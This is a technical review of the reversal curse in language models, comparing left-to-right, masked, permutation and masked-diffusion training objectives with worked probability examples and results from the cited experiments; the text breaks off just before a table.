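# Bidirectional and any-order training versus left-to-right training for reversing learned relations

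## The reversal failure and the parts of training that could cause it

The reversal curse is a language model's failure to recall a fact in the opposite order from the one it learned. A model trained on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" can often say who Tereshkova was, yet fail to name the first woman in space. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse* and ran the experiments that most later work builds on.

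Nearly all large language models learn by left-to-right training, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. One popular explanation attributes the reversal curse to this training order. When a sentence mentions Tereshkova before describing her, the model practises predicting the description from her name, but not her name from the description. Other explanations attribute the curse to the way information flows inside the network, or to the text itself.

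### What counts as a reversal

Here, a fact is two entities and a relation between them. A is the entity that comes first in the training sentence, and B is the second. The model must produce B when given A in a forward query, and A when given B in a reverse query.

If Ann is married to Bob, then Bob is married to Ann, so "is married to" is a symmetric relation. More often, a relation's inverse has a different name. The inverse of "parent of", for example, is "child of". *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a relation $R$ as a set of ordered pairs $(a, b)$ and its inverse $R^{-1}$ as the same pairs reversed, so $R$ is symmetric when $R^{-1} = R$. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also requires the relation to be one-to-one, so that each B leads back to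 exactly one A.

That requirement is easy to break with real facts. For example, "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has no single right answer, because other films premiered there besides *There's Still Tomorrow*. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), who give this example in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, fixed such questions by adding a detail, here the director, so that only one answer fitted.

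Many relations do not hold when their terms are swapped. For example, a test set used by Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* includes the sentence "Femp are more dangerous than glon", in which "femp" and "glon" are invented words. The sentence implies that glon are less dangerous than femp, so a model that concluded that glon are *more* dangerous would be over-reversing. The usual shorthand, "A is B", obscures this problem, since a sparrow is a bird but a bird need not be a sparrow. For that reason, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, treat "A is B" as schematic notation and count only reverse queries whose answer follows from the original fact.

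### The 2023 experiments

To get facts that no model could have seen in training, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent celebrities and descriptions, then paired them at random. In one group of facts, the name always came first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"). In the other, the description always came first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) notes, the two groups have no people in common, and each description fits only one person. Each group had 30 facts, and each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept its order. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, as a hint to the model that such sentences can be reversed. Berglund and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model further) on all 3,600 documents.

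The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, correctly answered 96.7% of forward queries about description-first facts and 50.0% of those about name-first facts. On reverse queries, it scored 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively. The difference between the two forward scores means less than it seems to, because the test required an exact match and a name is easier to match than a long description. The same caution applies to reverse scores in any work that reuses this test set, because the correct answer is a short name for name-first facts and a whole phrase for description-first facts.

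A model that scores zero might still have learned something, so Berglund and colleagues also looked at probabilities. They gave the model a description from a name-first fact and tested whether it assigned the correct name a higher probability than a random name from the data. None of the 12 comparisons (four model sizes with three training runs each) showed a significant difference. More data (40,000 documents) did not help the smallest GPT-3, and a different model family, Llama-1, behaved the same way.

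Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked for the child of each of those parents, it succeeded 33% of the time, with ten attempts per question and one correct answer counting as success. The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already produced in the other direction, so it could reverse about a third of what it could state forward. This is weaker evidence than the results for invented celebrities, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 trained on, and it may have learned to withhold personal information. However, Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed the same asymmetry. The researchers suspect that web text seldom puts the obscure parent before the famous child.

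When the prompt contained the fact in one order, along with three worked examples of reversing such a fact, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it correctly, with accuracy at or near 100%. So the models can perform the inference, but when given B, they fail to retrieve a fact that training has stored in their weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

### Whether current models still fail

Two controlled tests from 2026 also found the reversal failure. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small left-to-right model, as the baseline for a proposed change to the training data. They trained it on 100 randomly matched couples, always giving the wife and asking for the husband. Training error fell to zero, but reverse accuracy stayed at about zero. Parent-child pairs gave the same result. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that next-token prediction also gave near 0% accuracy on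 reverse queries, both with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and with a small model trained from scratch. None of these models is large, but the 2023 results did not improve with size from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which gives some reason to doubt that size alone would fix the failure.

The failure has become much milder on real-world facts. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts drawn from Wikipedia. They classified each question as direct or reverse according to which entity the Wikipedia text mentions first, and compared the two only on facts that a model could complete when given the original passage. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did better on direct questions. When GPT-5 used "thinking", writing out intermediate text before it answered, its gap shrank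 from 9 points to 2.

These numbers are consistent with the near-zero scores. A fact in Wikipedia has probably appeared in many other documents, some of which mention the entities in the opposite order, and a model that has seen both orders doesn't need to reverse the relation. The 9 points measure how often the failure affects a strong model in practice. Left-to-right models still fail almost completely in controlled tests, where the training data contains only one order.

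In a multiple-choice version of their test, Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any model, and were easier for nine models. They conclude that models hold the association in both directions and merely have trouble recalling it. That conclusion seems premature, because a multiple-choice question includes A among the options, so a model can work forward from each option and pick the one that leads to B, using only the direction it learned. Thinking may help for a similar reason, if the model lists candidates and checks each one forward, though Calderon and colleagues favour the view that thinking helps the model find what it has stored.

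### Objective, attention and data

Explanations of the reversal curse tend to conflate three features of training that can vary separately. The first is the objective, which determines which tokens the model must predict and which tokens it predicts them from. The second is the attention pattern, which determines which positions in the text each position can draw information from. The third is the data, particularly the order in which its sentences mention A and B.

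Take the sentence "Ann married Bob" and suppose that each word is one token. The next-token loss, the quantity that left-to-right training tries to make small, is

$$L_{\text{next}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. For the example this comes to

$$-\log p(\text{Ann}) \;-\; \log p(\text{married} \mid \text{Ann}) \;-\; \log p(\text{Bob} \mid \text{Ann married}).$$

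Training makes each of these probabilities larger. The last term teaches the model to produce Bob from Ann. Ann appears as a target only in the opening term, where there is nothing to predict it from. The reverse query "Bob married …" calls for $p(\text{Ann} \mid \text{Bob married})$, and no term of the sum contains it. (A failure to learn the same joint probability when the predictions run in another order is what Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, mean by their title.)

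BERT, a model from 2018, learns by a different objective, fixed-rate masking. It hides some tokens behind a special mask token, written $\square$ below, and predicts them from everything still visible:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is hidden}] \, \log p(x_t \mid \hat{x}),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the sentence with its gaps and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a hidden token and 0 for any other. If the mask lands on Ann, the loss for the example is $-\log p(\text{Ann} \mid \square \text{ married Bob})$. If it lands on Bob, the loss is $-\log p(\text{Bob} \mid \text{Ann married } \square)$. Over many passes through the data the model practises both, so Ann does become something to predict from Bob. It does so with Bob on the right, however, while the reverse query puts Bob on the left, and Jeon and colleagues point out that the objective by itself does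 not explain how the model gets from one to the other.

The share of hidden tokens matters too. BERT selects 15% of tokens for prediction. According to *BERT* (2018), training replaces four fifths of those with the mask token and a tenth with random words. The model therefore gets a training signal from only 15% of the text in each batch, and may need more training steps than a left-to-right model, which learns from every token. At this rate, a sentence as short as "Ann married Bob" would have no token selected about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). Coda-Forno and colleagues chose which positions to mask in their three-token facts instead of using the 15% rule. Uniform-rate masking, which draws a new share for each example, is another alternative.

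Transformers, the networks behind all these models, use attention to move information between positions. With causal attention, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Models that use it, such as GPT and Llama, are called decoder-only. With bidirectional attention, every position can draw on every other, as in BERT, and the model is called an encoder. Next-token prediction is usually paired with causal attention because a model with access to later tokens would copy the answer. Mask prediction is usually paired with bidirectional attention because without the later tokens the model would have nothing to recover Ann from.

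But these pairings are not required. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a decoder-only model on text that gives a masked copy of the sentence and then the full sentence, so the model has already read "$\square$ married Bob" when it has to write "Ann". The attention is still causal, and the model still has to produce A from B. Kitouni and colleagues report that naive training with bidirectional attention does not make retrieval reliable. Attending in both directions is of little use if the objective never requires the model to predict A.

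The training data can vary while the attention pattern and the objective stay fixed. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) keep the left-to-right objective and also train the model on each text in reverse order. *DiffER* (2026) instead studies a masked diffusion model, which has bidirectional attention, learns to fill in text masked at random rates, and generates text by filling in masked positions step by step. Its attention and objective should both protect it from the reversal failure, but it collapsed on reverse queries such as "Whose parent is B?". *DiffER* attributes this to data that mostly run in one direction. The collapse alone does not prove that diagnosis, and *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists other possible causes, including names that masking breaks into fragments. The collapse does show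 that combining bidirectional attention with a masking objective does not guarantee that a model can reverse learned relations.

### Two ways to test for reversal

Experiments on the reversal curse follow one of two designs, and papers do not always make clear which. In a forward-only test, the training data that the experimenters control contains no reversed examples. One example is Ma and colleagues' baseline, which uses 100 couples. In a mixed test, the model trains on the tested facts in one direction and on many other facts in both. Coda-Forno and colleagues built their cleanest test this way, from 1,000 made-up entities and 20 relations, each with a named inverse. This gave 20,000 facts, or 40,000 sequences counting both directions. They trained on all of these except the reversed versions of 200 facts.

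A score of zero means different things in the two designs. To pass a forward-only test, a model must link B back to A, know that the relation can be reversed, and know what the inverse is called. A pretrained Llama presumably knows from its earlier training how "husband" and "wife" are related. A model trained from scratch on forward facts alone can't learn what the symbol for the inverse relation means if that symbol never occurs in training, so its failure is little evidence about the objective. The mixed test teaches the model the inverse relation. It also gives the model practice, since each entity is A in 20 facts, and a model that fails on one of them has usually had to produce the same name in reversed sentences about the others. Failure on the mixed test is therefore much stronger evidence that the link from B to A is missing.

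A high score is more impressive in a forward-only test than in a mixed test, provided that the model has not simply started reversing everything. In a mixed test, it shows that a model trained with the objective can extend a pattern of reversal to new facts after thousands of demonstrations. It doesn't show whether the model would reverse a relation that the data only ever state in one direction, and the score is partly due to the demonstrations, which are themselves a change to the data.

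Left-to-right training fails under both designs, so the choice between them hardly matters for that baseline. Berglund and colleagues had an early mixed case in another of their experiments, which taught Llama-1 models 1,100 question-answer pairs through instructions that put the answer first. For 1,000 of the pairs, the data also included the question followed by its answer. On the remaining 100, the models still scored below 7%, compared with more than 80% when the instructions put the question first. The choice of design does matter when comparing the proposed remedies. If one objective scores 90% in a mixed test and another scores 60% in a forward-only test, we can't tell which is better. The name of a test set doesn't identify the design, because the same set can be adapted to either. The invented celebrities come with 30 of their 90 facts in both orders, Coda-Forno and colleagues used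 them with a 50% split, and dropping the two-way facts gives a forward-only test made of the same sentences.

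## Why learning one order of prediction does not teach another

The next-token loss for "Ann married Bob" contains no term that predicts Ann from Bob. That prediction can still be calculated from the terms the loss does contain, because how often each wife appears and which husband follows her are enough to infer the wife from the husband. The missing term therefore does not explain the reversal curse on its own. Kitouni and colleagues attribute the failure to trained networks being sensitive to the order of prediction, which makes no difference in probability theory.

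### The same probability in every order

A left-to-right model gives a whole sequence a probability by multiplying its predictions of single tokens. For $D$ tokens, the chain rule of probability gives

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_D)=\prod_{t=1}^{D}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

This product is one factorization of the sequence. Predicting the tokens in a different order gives another. If $\sigma(t)$ is the position that the model predicts at step $t$, then

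$$p(x_1,\dots,x_D)=\prod_{t=1}^{D}p(x_{\sigma(t)}\mid x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,x_{\sigma(t-1)}).$$

A sequence of $D$ tokens can be predicted in $D!$ orders, which is 6 for three tokens and about $2.4\times10^{18}$ for twenty. Changing the order of prediction does not change the text, so "Ann" remains the first word of the sentence even if the model predicts it last.

For a true probability distribution, all $D!$ products are equal. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves this by writing each factor as the joint probability of the new token and the tokens predicted before it, divided by the probability of the tokens predicted before it. Multiplying these ratios cancels everything except the probability of the full sequence, which does not depend on the order.

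With two tokens, the equality is

$$p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)=p(x_2)\,p(x_1\mid x_2).$$

Left-to-right training fits the two factors on the left. A network with parameters $\theta$ also produces some value for the factors on the right, but training never checks those values, so nothing forces the two sides to match. Kitouni and colleagues turn this into a definition. A model $p_\theta$ that learned in the order $\sigma_0$ suffers from the factorization curse if, for some other order $\sigma$,

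$$\prod_{t}p_\theta(x_{\sigma(t)}\mid x_{\sigma(<t)})\neq\prod_{t}p_\theta(x_{\sigma_0(t)}\mid x_{\sigma_0(<t)}),$$

where $\sigma(<t)$ stands for the positions predicted before step $t$. The model may be perfect in its training order and poor in another.

The reversal curse is then one case of a wider problem. Kitouni and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorized a list of footballers, with each name followed by the player's position, nationality and statistics. When asked for a player of a given nationality in a given position, the model has to predict the name from a few of the attributes. It was not trained to do that, and may name a player who does not exist.

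### Four couples

Suppose the entire training set is four equally common two-token strings, each with the wife first: "Ann Bob", "Cara Dan", "Eve Finn" and "Gina Hugh". A left-to-right model fits this data perfectly if it gives each wife probability 1/4 as the first token and then gives her husband probability 1. Each string then has probability 1/4, so the average loss per string is $\log 4\approx1.39$, the lowest possible on this data.

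Bayes' rule gives the reverse prediction:

$$p(\text{Ann}\mid\text{Bob})=\frac{p(\text{Ann})\,p(\text{Bob}\mid\text{Ann})}{\sum_{w}p(w)\,p(\text{Bob}\mid w)}=\frac{\tfrac14\cdot1}{\tfrac14\cdot1+0+0+0}=1,$$

where $w$ runs over the four wives. So the forward model already settles the answer with certainty.

The network does not carry out this calculation when someone asks it about Bob. The calculation takes a separate run of the network for each wife, then a sum and a division, while a query is a single run with Bob as the input. The output of that run depends on how the weights respond to Bob, and training has not shaped that response because nothing follows Bob in this data. If the network still gives all eight names an equal chance, its probability for Ann given Bob is 1/8. Even with the correct probability of 1/4 for Bob, the product in the reverse order is 1/32, when it should be 1/4.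 Changing the 1/8 to 1 or 0 would leave the training loss at exactly 1.39.

A network would easily learn to do the inversion internally for four couples, but ordinary text has far more candidates. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $1.25\times10^{14}$ different three-token names. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) makes the general point that factorizing from left to right makes it easy to sample a continuation but intractable to sample from other conditional distributions. According to *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way* (2022), a model with a fixed order can efficiently handle partial evidence only when the known tokens come first in that order. A reverse query doesn't meet this condition because it supplies the end of the fact and the model must predict the beginning.

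*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that computing exact conditional probabilities is #P-hard even when the only constraint is how a sequence of a given length ends. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle. The result concerns the worst case among arbitrary models, so it cannot explain why a network fails on four couples, or on the 30 invented celebrities of the 2023 experiments. It rules out a general shortcut from forward predictions to reverse ones, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. When there is a short list of candidates, as in a multiple-choice test, the inversion takes little computation.

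### What training does to the weights

The four-couple example assumed that training does not change the response to Bob. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove this for two simple models in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* by tracking how their weights change during gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts weights to lower the loss.

The simpler of the two reads one token $x$ and scores each possible next token $y$ as $x^\top\Theta y$, where $\Theta$ is a table of learned weights. If each token is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the score for token $j$ after token $i$ is the entry $\Theta_{ij}$, while the score for the reverse direction is a different entry, $\Theta_{ji}$. Training on the pair $(i,j)$ raises $\Theta_{ij}$ but not $\Theta_{ji}$. The theorem covers random token vectors with enough dimensions to be nearly perpendicular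 to one another. It shows that the training loss can become arbitrarily small while the loss on the held-out reverse pair remains high. This also holds when training starts from a pretrained model, provided that the new pairs start out near chance in both directions.

The other model is a one-layer transformer that learns three-token sentences, "A → B" and "B ← A", in which each arrow is a single token standing for a relation or its inverse. Here the prediction after the first two tokens depends on a table $Y$ with one row and one column for each of the $M$ tokens in the vocabulary:

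$$p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)=\frac{\exp(Y_{x_1,x_3})}{\sum_{x'}\exp(Y_{x_1,x'})}.$$

One training step on the sentence $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ changes the table by

$$\Delta Y=\eta\,\mathbf{x}_1(\mathbf{x}_3-\boldsymbol{\alpha})^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ is the list of probabilities that the model currently predicts, and $\mathbf{x}_1$ and $\mathbf{x}_3$ are vectors with a single 1. Because $\mathbf{x}_1$ has only one nonzero entry, the step changes only one row. "Ann → Bob" raises the entry for Bob in Ann's row and lowers the other entries in that row. Bob's row would change only if some training sentence began with Bob, and none does. The forward probability therefore approaches 1, while the reverse probability never rises above $1/M$, the level of a random guess. Zhu and colleagues call this an asymmetry of the weights.

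The proof assumes that the effective weights start at zero, that each entity is a single token belonging to only one pair, and that the model learns from one sentence at a time (larger batches make no essential difference). It also assumes that the last token of the prompt does not attend to itself. This last assumption matters because the last token in "Bob ←" is the arrow, so the arrow has no influence on the answer, and $x_2$ is missing from the right-hand side of the formula for the prediction. The model is effectively a lookup table from the first entity to the answer. Its training data includes other pairs in both directions, as in a mixed test, but its failure to generalize from them is not surprising, because it cannot represent the rule that ← undoes →, however many pairs demonstrate it.

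The experiments in the same paper use full transformers, which do read the relation token. Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style network on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 pairs in one direction. Over ten runs, it learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the 60 missing directions. Its scores for those directions stayed near zero, as the theory predicts. The failure also appeared with 12 and 48 layers, with names of two or three tokens, and with other ways of encoding position.

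A loss that treated both directions alike would avoid this asymmetry, but Zhu and colleagues point out that it would also teach a model to infer "tall is John" from "John is tall".

The theorem does not rule out reversal from left-to-right training. Ma and colleagues analyse a one-layer model in which the relation token affects the prediction and the inverse relation is represented as the exact negative of the forward one, so the connection between the two is built in. Training on forward facts alone still leaves all the candidate wives equally likely. But if the data also contains statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", the correct wife becomes more likely than the others, even though no training sentence leads from Bob to Alice.

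The reason is that this model stores its table as a product of two matrices. Gradient descent on such a product tends towards tables with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the table's singular values), which favours tables whose columns resemble each other. A table with only two names shows the effect. Let the columns stand for the input (Alice, Bob) and the rows for the answer (Alice, Bob):

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&?\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

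The forward fact fills the lower left entry, and the two identity statements fill the diagonal. Setting the remaining entry, the reverse fact, to 0 gives a nuclear norm of about 2.24, while setting it to 1 gives 2, so the solution with the smaller norm includes the reverse fact. Without the identity statements, the table with the smallest norm has zeros everywhere except in the forward entry. Ma and colleagues raised reverse accuracy from zero to about 50% in a 1-billion-parameter model with a version of the data that includes identity statements. So the curse comes from left-to-right training combined with data that gives the model no other reason to connect the two directions.

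### Predictions of the factorization account

If the problem is a missing order of prediction, some apparently sensible remedies should fail. One is to train on every text with its tokens reversed. Take "Ann Lee married Bob Ray", with one token per word. Reversed, it becomes "Ray Bob married Lee Ann", and from this the model learns two predictions about the wife's name:

$$p(\text{Lee}\mid\text{Ray Bob married})\quad\text{and}\quad p(\text{Ann}\mid\text{Ray Bob married Lee}).$$

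To answer a question in normal English, the model has to predict "Ann" from the husband alone, and then "Lee" from the husband and "Ann". Training on reversed tokens teaches it to predict "Lee" first and then "Ann". Both orders are valid factorizations of the probability of the full name, but learning one does not teach the other. Reversing the tokens therefore moves the factorization curse from the order of the sentence to the order of the tokens within the name. The model might well be able to give the answer in reversed tokens if the question were also reversed.

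The account also predicts that token reversal should work for single-token names, which have no internal order. For longer names, the reversal has to keep each name intact ("Bob Ray married Ann Lee"), which requires first finding where the names begin and end. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with multi-token names. Token reversal left reverse accuracy at zero, while reversal by whole names solved the task.

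BERT's fixed-rate masking should also work poorly for long names. To produce a name from the other entity alone, a model needs training examples that hide the whole name. If training hides each token independently with a probability of 15%, it hides all of a two-token name 2.25% of the time, a three-token name 0.34% of the time, and a five-token name about once in 13,000 times. If it instead hides exactly 15% of a 20-token text, it hides three tokens, so a four-token name is never fully hidden. When only part of a name is hidden, the visible part helps the model predict the rest. Kitouni and colleagues add that a model trained with 85% of each text visible may do badly when it has to write a long answer from scratch.

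Neither problem depends on direction, so fixed-rate masking should do badly on forward queries as well. In the retrieval test, it got only about a fifth of answers right in each direction. This supports the account over two alternatives. If bidirectional training were enough to fix reversal, accuracy should have been high, and if the difficulty lay in reversal itself, accuracy should have differed between the two directions.

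More parameters should not help either, since a larger network minimizes the same sum with the same term missing. The flat GPT-3 results fit this prediction, as do the results of Zhu and colleagues from 12 to 48 layers. This is the weakest of the predictions, though, because a larger network could still generalize to the reverse prediction without being directly trained on it.

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this idea more directly by changing which tokens a model ever has to predict. In mixed tests on three datasets, encoders trained with masking scored between 60% and 100% on reverse queries. When the researchers never masked A, and changed nothing else, accuracy fell to 0% on all three. Accuracy collapsed in the same way for left-to-right models fine-tuned with masking. A model evidently has to be trained to produce A before it can answer reverse queries.

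For encoders, however, that practice was not enough. On three-token facts, hiding only A did not reliably work, and encoders succeeded only when both A and B were among the tokens that training could hide. The factorization account does not explain this, because hiding Ann in "Ann married Bob" already trains the model to predict Ann from Bob.

### How big the mismatch is, and which strings it concerns

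Taken literally, the definition of the factorization curse applies to almost every network, because it requires only that two products of learned numbers differ, and such products almost never match exactly. Luo and colleagues found that exact agreement is hard to reach even when each order gets its own training. They trained 27 GPT-2 models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, reading forwards, backwards or in a fixed scrambled order. In theory, all should reach the same perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The forward and backward models came close, with a correlation above 0.99 across test passages, but the forward models were consistently better, and the gap grew with model size, from 0.19 to 0.67 standard deviations. The scrambled models did far worse than either. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, likewise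 found a small but very consistent difference between predicting the next token and predicting the previous one.

The reversal curse is a much larger mismatch than the small forward-backward difference. In the four-couple example, the reverse prediction should be 1 and is 1/8, and in the 2023 experiments GPT-3 gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. Reporting how far apart the log probabilities are would therefore be more informative than reporting whether they differ. Even the size of that gap would be an imperfect guide to performance on reverse queries, because the definition compares whole products of probabilities. A model could give Bob the wrong overall probability, and so violate the equality, while still naming his wife correctly every time.

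A more serious difficulty is that the chain rule only relates different orders of prediction for the same string, such as "Ann married Bob". A reverse query puts Bob to the left of the gap instead of the right, so its answer completes a different string, "Bob married Ann". The four-couple example ignored this difference. A network given Bob as its first token predicts what comes after Bob, not what came before it.

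The chain rule does not connect the probabilities of two different strings. Suppose a corpus contains "Ann married Bob" but never "Bob married Ann". A perfect model of that corpus would give "Bob married Ann" a probability of zero in all six orders of prediction. Its factorizations would agree exactly, so it would be free of the factorization curse, but it could still fail every reverse query. The proof by Zhu and colleagues also concerns the reversed string, since its test sentence is "B ← A". The proof supports the claim that forward training does not teach reverse answers, but it does not show that a mismatch between factorizations is the cause.

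Kitouni and colleagues acknowledge the difference in an appendix, but treat answering a reverse question as roughly the same as predicting the wanted entity last, given everything else in the original sentence. A real question also contains new words, such as "The answer to the question is", and they make a "weak assumption" that such differences hardly matter compared with the entities and the relation. The assumption is stronger than they suggest, because it also has to cover Bob's move from the right of the gap to the left, and it has to hold for "married" without implying that "Femp are more dangerous than glon" also means glon are more dangerous than femp. Any benefit that carries over from the original sentence to the reverse question has to come from the way the network stores what it learns, or from other sentences in its data.

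## How any-order training works

Any-order training on "Ann married Bob" teaches a model to predict each word from any subset of the others, including Ann from Bob, which left-to-right training leaves out. The two main methods are permutation training, which predicts each text's tokens in a random order, and uniform-rate masking, which hides a random share of the tokens for the model to predict. Their losses are the same on average.

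### Predicting tokens in a random order

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) brought permutation training to large language models in *XLNet*. They wanted a better alternative to BERT for tasks such as question answering, and none of their tests involved reversing a fact.

For each training text of $D$ tokens, the procedure draws an order $\sigma$ at random from all $D!$ orders. The model then predicts each token from the tokens that precede it in that order. The loss is

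$$L_{\text{perm}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\sum_{t=1}^{D}\log p(x_{\sigma(t)}\mid x_{\sigma(<t)}),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}$ means the average over orders. Each token keeps the position signal of its original place in the text. If the order for "Ann married Bob" is 3, 1, 2, the model first predicts Bob from nothing, then Ann from "□ □ Bob", and finally "married" from "Ann □ Bob".

Ann comes first in two of the six orders, last in two, and in the middle in the other two. So on average the loss gives the prediction of Ann these weights:

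| What the model sees | Weight |
|---|---|
| □ □ □ | 1/3 |
| □ married □ | 1/6 |
| □ □ Bob | 1/6 |
| □ married Bob | 1/3 |

Left-to-right training puts a weight of 1 on the top row and 0 on the others. The weights add up to 1 in both cases, so permutation training gives the model no more practice at predicting Ann than left-to-right training does. It spreads that practice over more contexts, with two thirds going to the three that left-to-right training doesn't use.

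In longer texts the practice gets very thin. Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, give the weight for any case. If a particular set of $h$ tokens is hidden, the prediction of one of them has weight

$$\frac{1}{D\binom{D-1}{h-1}}.$$

In a 20-token text with a particular ten tokens hidden, the chance that a random order trains the model to predict a particular hidden token from exactly the ten visible ones is about one in 1.8 million. A model can't learn each of these predictions separately, so any-order training only works if training on some of them improves the others.

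The loss has no term that compares one order with another. The orders come to assign similar probabilities to a text because the model learns them all from the same data, and only to the extent that it learns them well. Kitouni and colleagues point out that, by Jensen's inequality, the average log probability over orders can never exceed the log of the average probability. The two are equal only when every order gives the text the same probability, so inconsistency between orders indirectly raises the loss.

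### From random orders to random masking rates

Permutation training requires the model to keep track of an order. Kitouni and colleagues show in two steps that the order can be removed from the loss. First, a sum of $D$ terms is $D$ times their average, so the sum over steps can become an average over a randomly drawn step $t$:

$$L_{\text{perm}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\;D\log p(x_{\sigma(t)}\mid x_{\sigma(<t)}).$$

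At step $t$ the model can see $t-1$ tokens, and the other $D-t+1$ are hidden. Because the order is random, each hidden token is equally likely to be the next target. Averaging the prediction over all the hidden tokens therefore leaves the expected loss unchanged:

$$L_{\text{perm}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\;\frac{D}{D-t+1}\sum_{\tau\in\sigma(\geq t)}\log p(x_{\tau}\mid x_{\sigma(<t)}).$$

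Here $\sigma(\geq t)$ is the set of hidden positions. The order now matters only through which tokens are hidden, and this gives a simple training procedure:

1. Draw a number $h$ between 1 and $D$, with every value equally likely.
2. Hide $h$ tokens at random.
3. Predict all the hidden tokens at once from the visible ones.
4. Add up their losses and multiply by $D/h$.

The last step of uniform-rate masking keeps heavily masked examples from dominating the loss just because they contain more predictions. Each pass trains the model to predict about half of the tokens on average, far more than BERT's 15%.

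Two tokens are enough to check the result. For the string "Ann Bob", permutation training uses each of the two orders half the time, and its loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log p(\text{Ann})+\log p(\text{Bob}\mid\text{Ann})\big]-\tfrac12\big[\log p(\text{Bob})+\log p(\text{Ann}\mid\text{Bob})\big].$$

Uniform-rate masking hides both tokens half the time, with weight $2/2=1$, which contributes $-\tfrac12[\log p(\text{Ann})+\log p(\text{Bob})]$. The other half of the time it hides one token, with weight $2/1=2$. Each token is hidden in half of those cases, which cancels the 2 and leaves $-\tfrac12[\log p(\text{Ann}\mid\text{Bob})+\log p(\text{Bob}\mid\text{Ann})]$. The total contains the same four terms with the same weights.

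Yang and colleagues criticized BERT for predicting hidden tokens independently. If "Ann Lee" is hidden, BERT predicts "Ann" and "Lee" separately, while permutation training predicts one of them using the other. Uniform-rate masking also predicts them separately when both are hidden, but the equality still holds because other examples hide only one of them. Independent prediction causes trouble if a model fills in several positions at once when generating text, since it could combine one person's first name with another's surname. Filling in one token at a time avoids this.

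### The masked diffusion loss

Masked diffusion models reach the same objective by a different route. Diffusion models learn to undo a process that gradually destroys data, and here the process is masking. Training draws a rate $r$ between 0 and 1 and hides each token independently with probability $r$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{diff}}=\int_0^1\frac{1}{r}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\text{ hidden}}-\log p(x_i\mid\hat{x})\Big]dr,$$

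where $\hat{x}$ is the text with its gaps. Papers usually write the rate as $t$, so the factor in front is known as the $1/t$ weight. At rate $r$ about $rD$ tokens are hidden, so $1/r$ does the same job as $D/h$.

The match is exact. A particular set of $h$ hidden tokens comes up with probability $r^h(1-r)^{D-h}$, so its total weight in the loss is

$$\int_0^1\frac1r\,r^h(1-r)^{D-h}\,dr=\frac{(h-1)!\,(D-h)!}{D!}=\frac{1}{D\binom{D-1}{h-1}},$$

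the same weight as in permutation training. Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data*, prove the equivalence starting from the more complicated loss that earlier diffusion models used. They also trained the same small network with four equivalent versions of the loss. Perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles ranged from 38.3 to 40.0, which they put down to differences in how each version estimates the loss from limited samples. So the choice of version has some effect in practice, but a small one.

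### When the masking rate matters

To prepare a model for a reverse query, training should hide the whole name and leave the description visible. Fixed-rate masking rarely hides all of a long name, and how often it also leaves the description visible depends on the masking rate. The calculation below is not from the cited papers, and it assumes that training hides each token independently.

Suppose the name has $k$ tokens and the description has $m$. Fixed-rate masking at 15% produces the pattern with probability $0.15^k\times0.85^m$. For uniform-rate masking, the probability is an average over all rates:

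$$\int_0^1 r^k(1-r)^m\,dr=\frac{k!\,m!}{(k+m+1)!}.$$

With a five-token description, the probabilities are:

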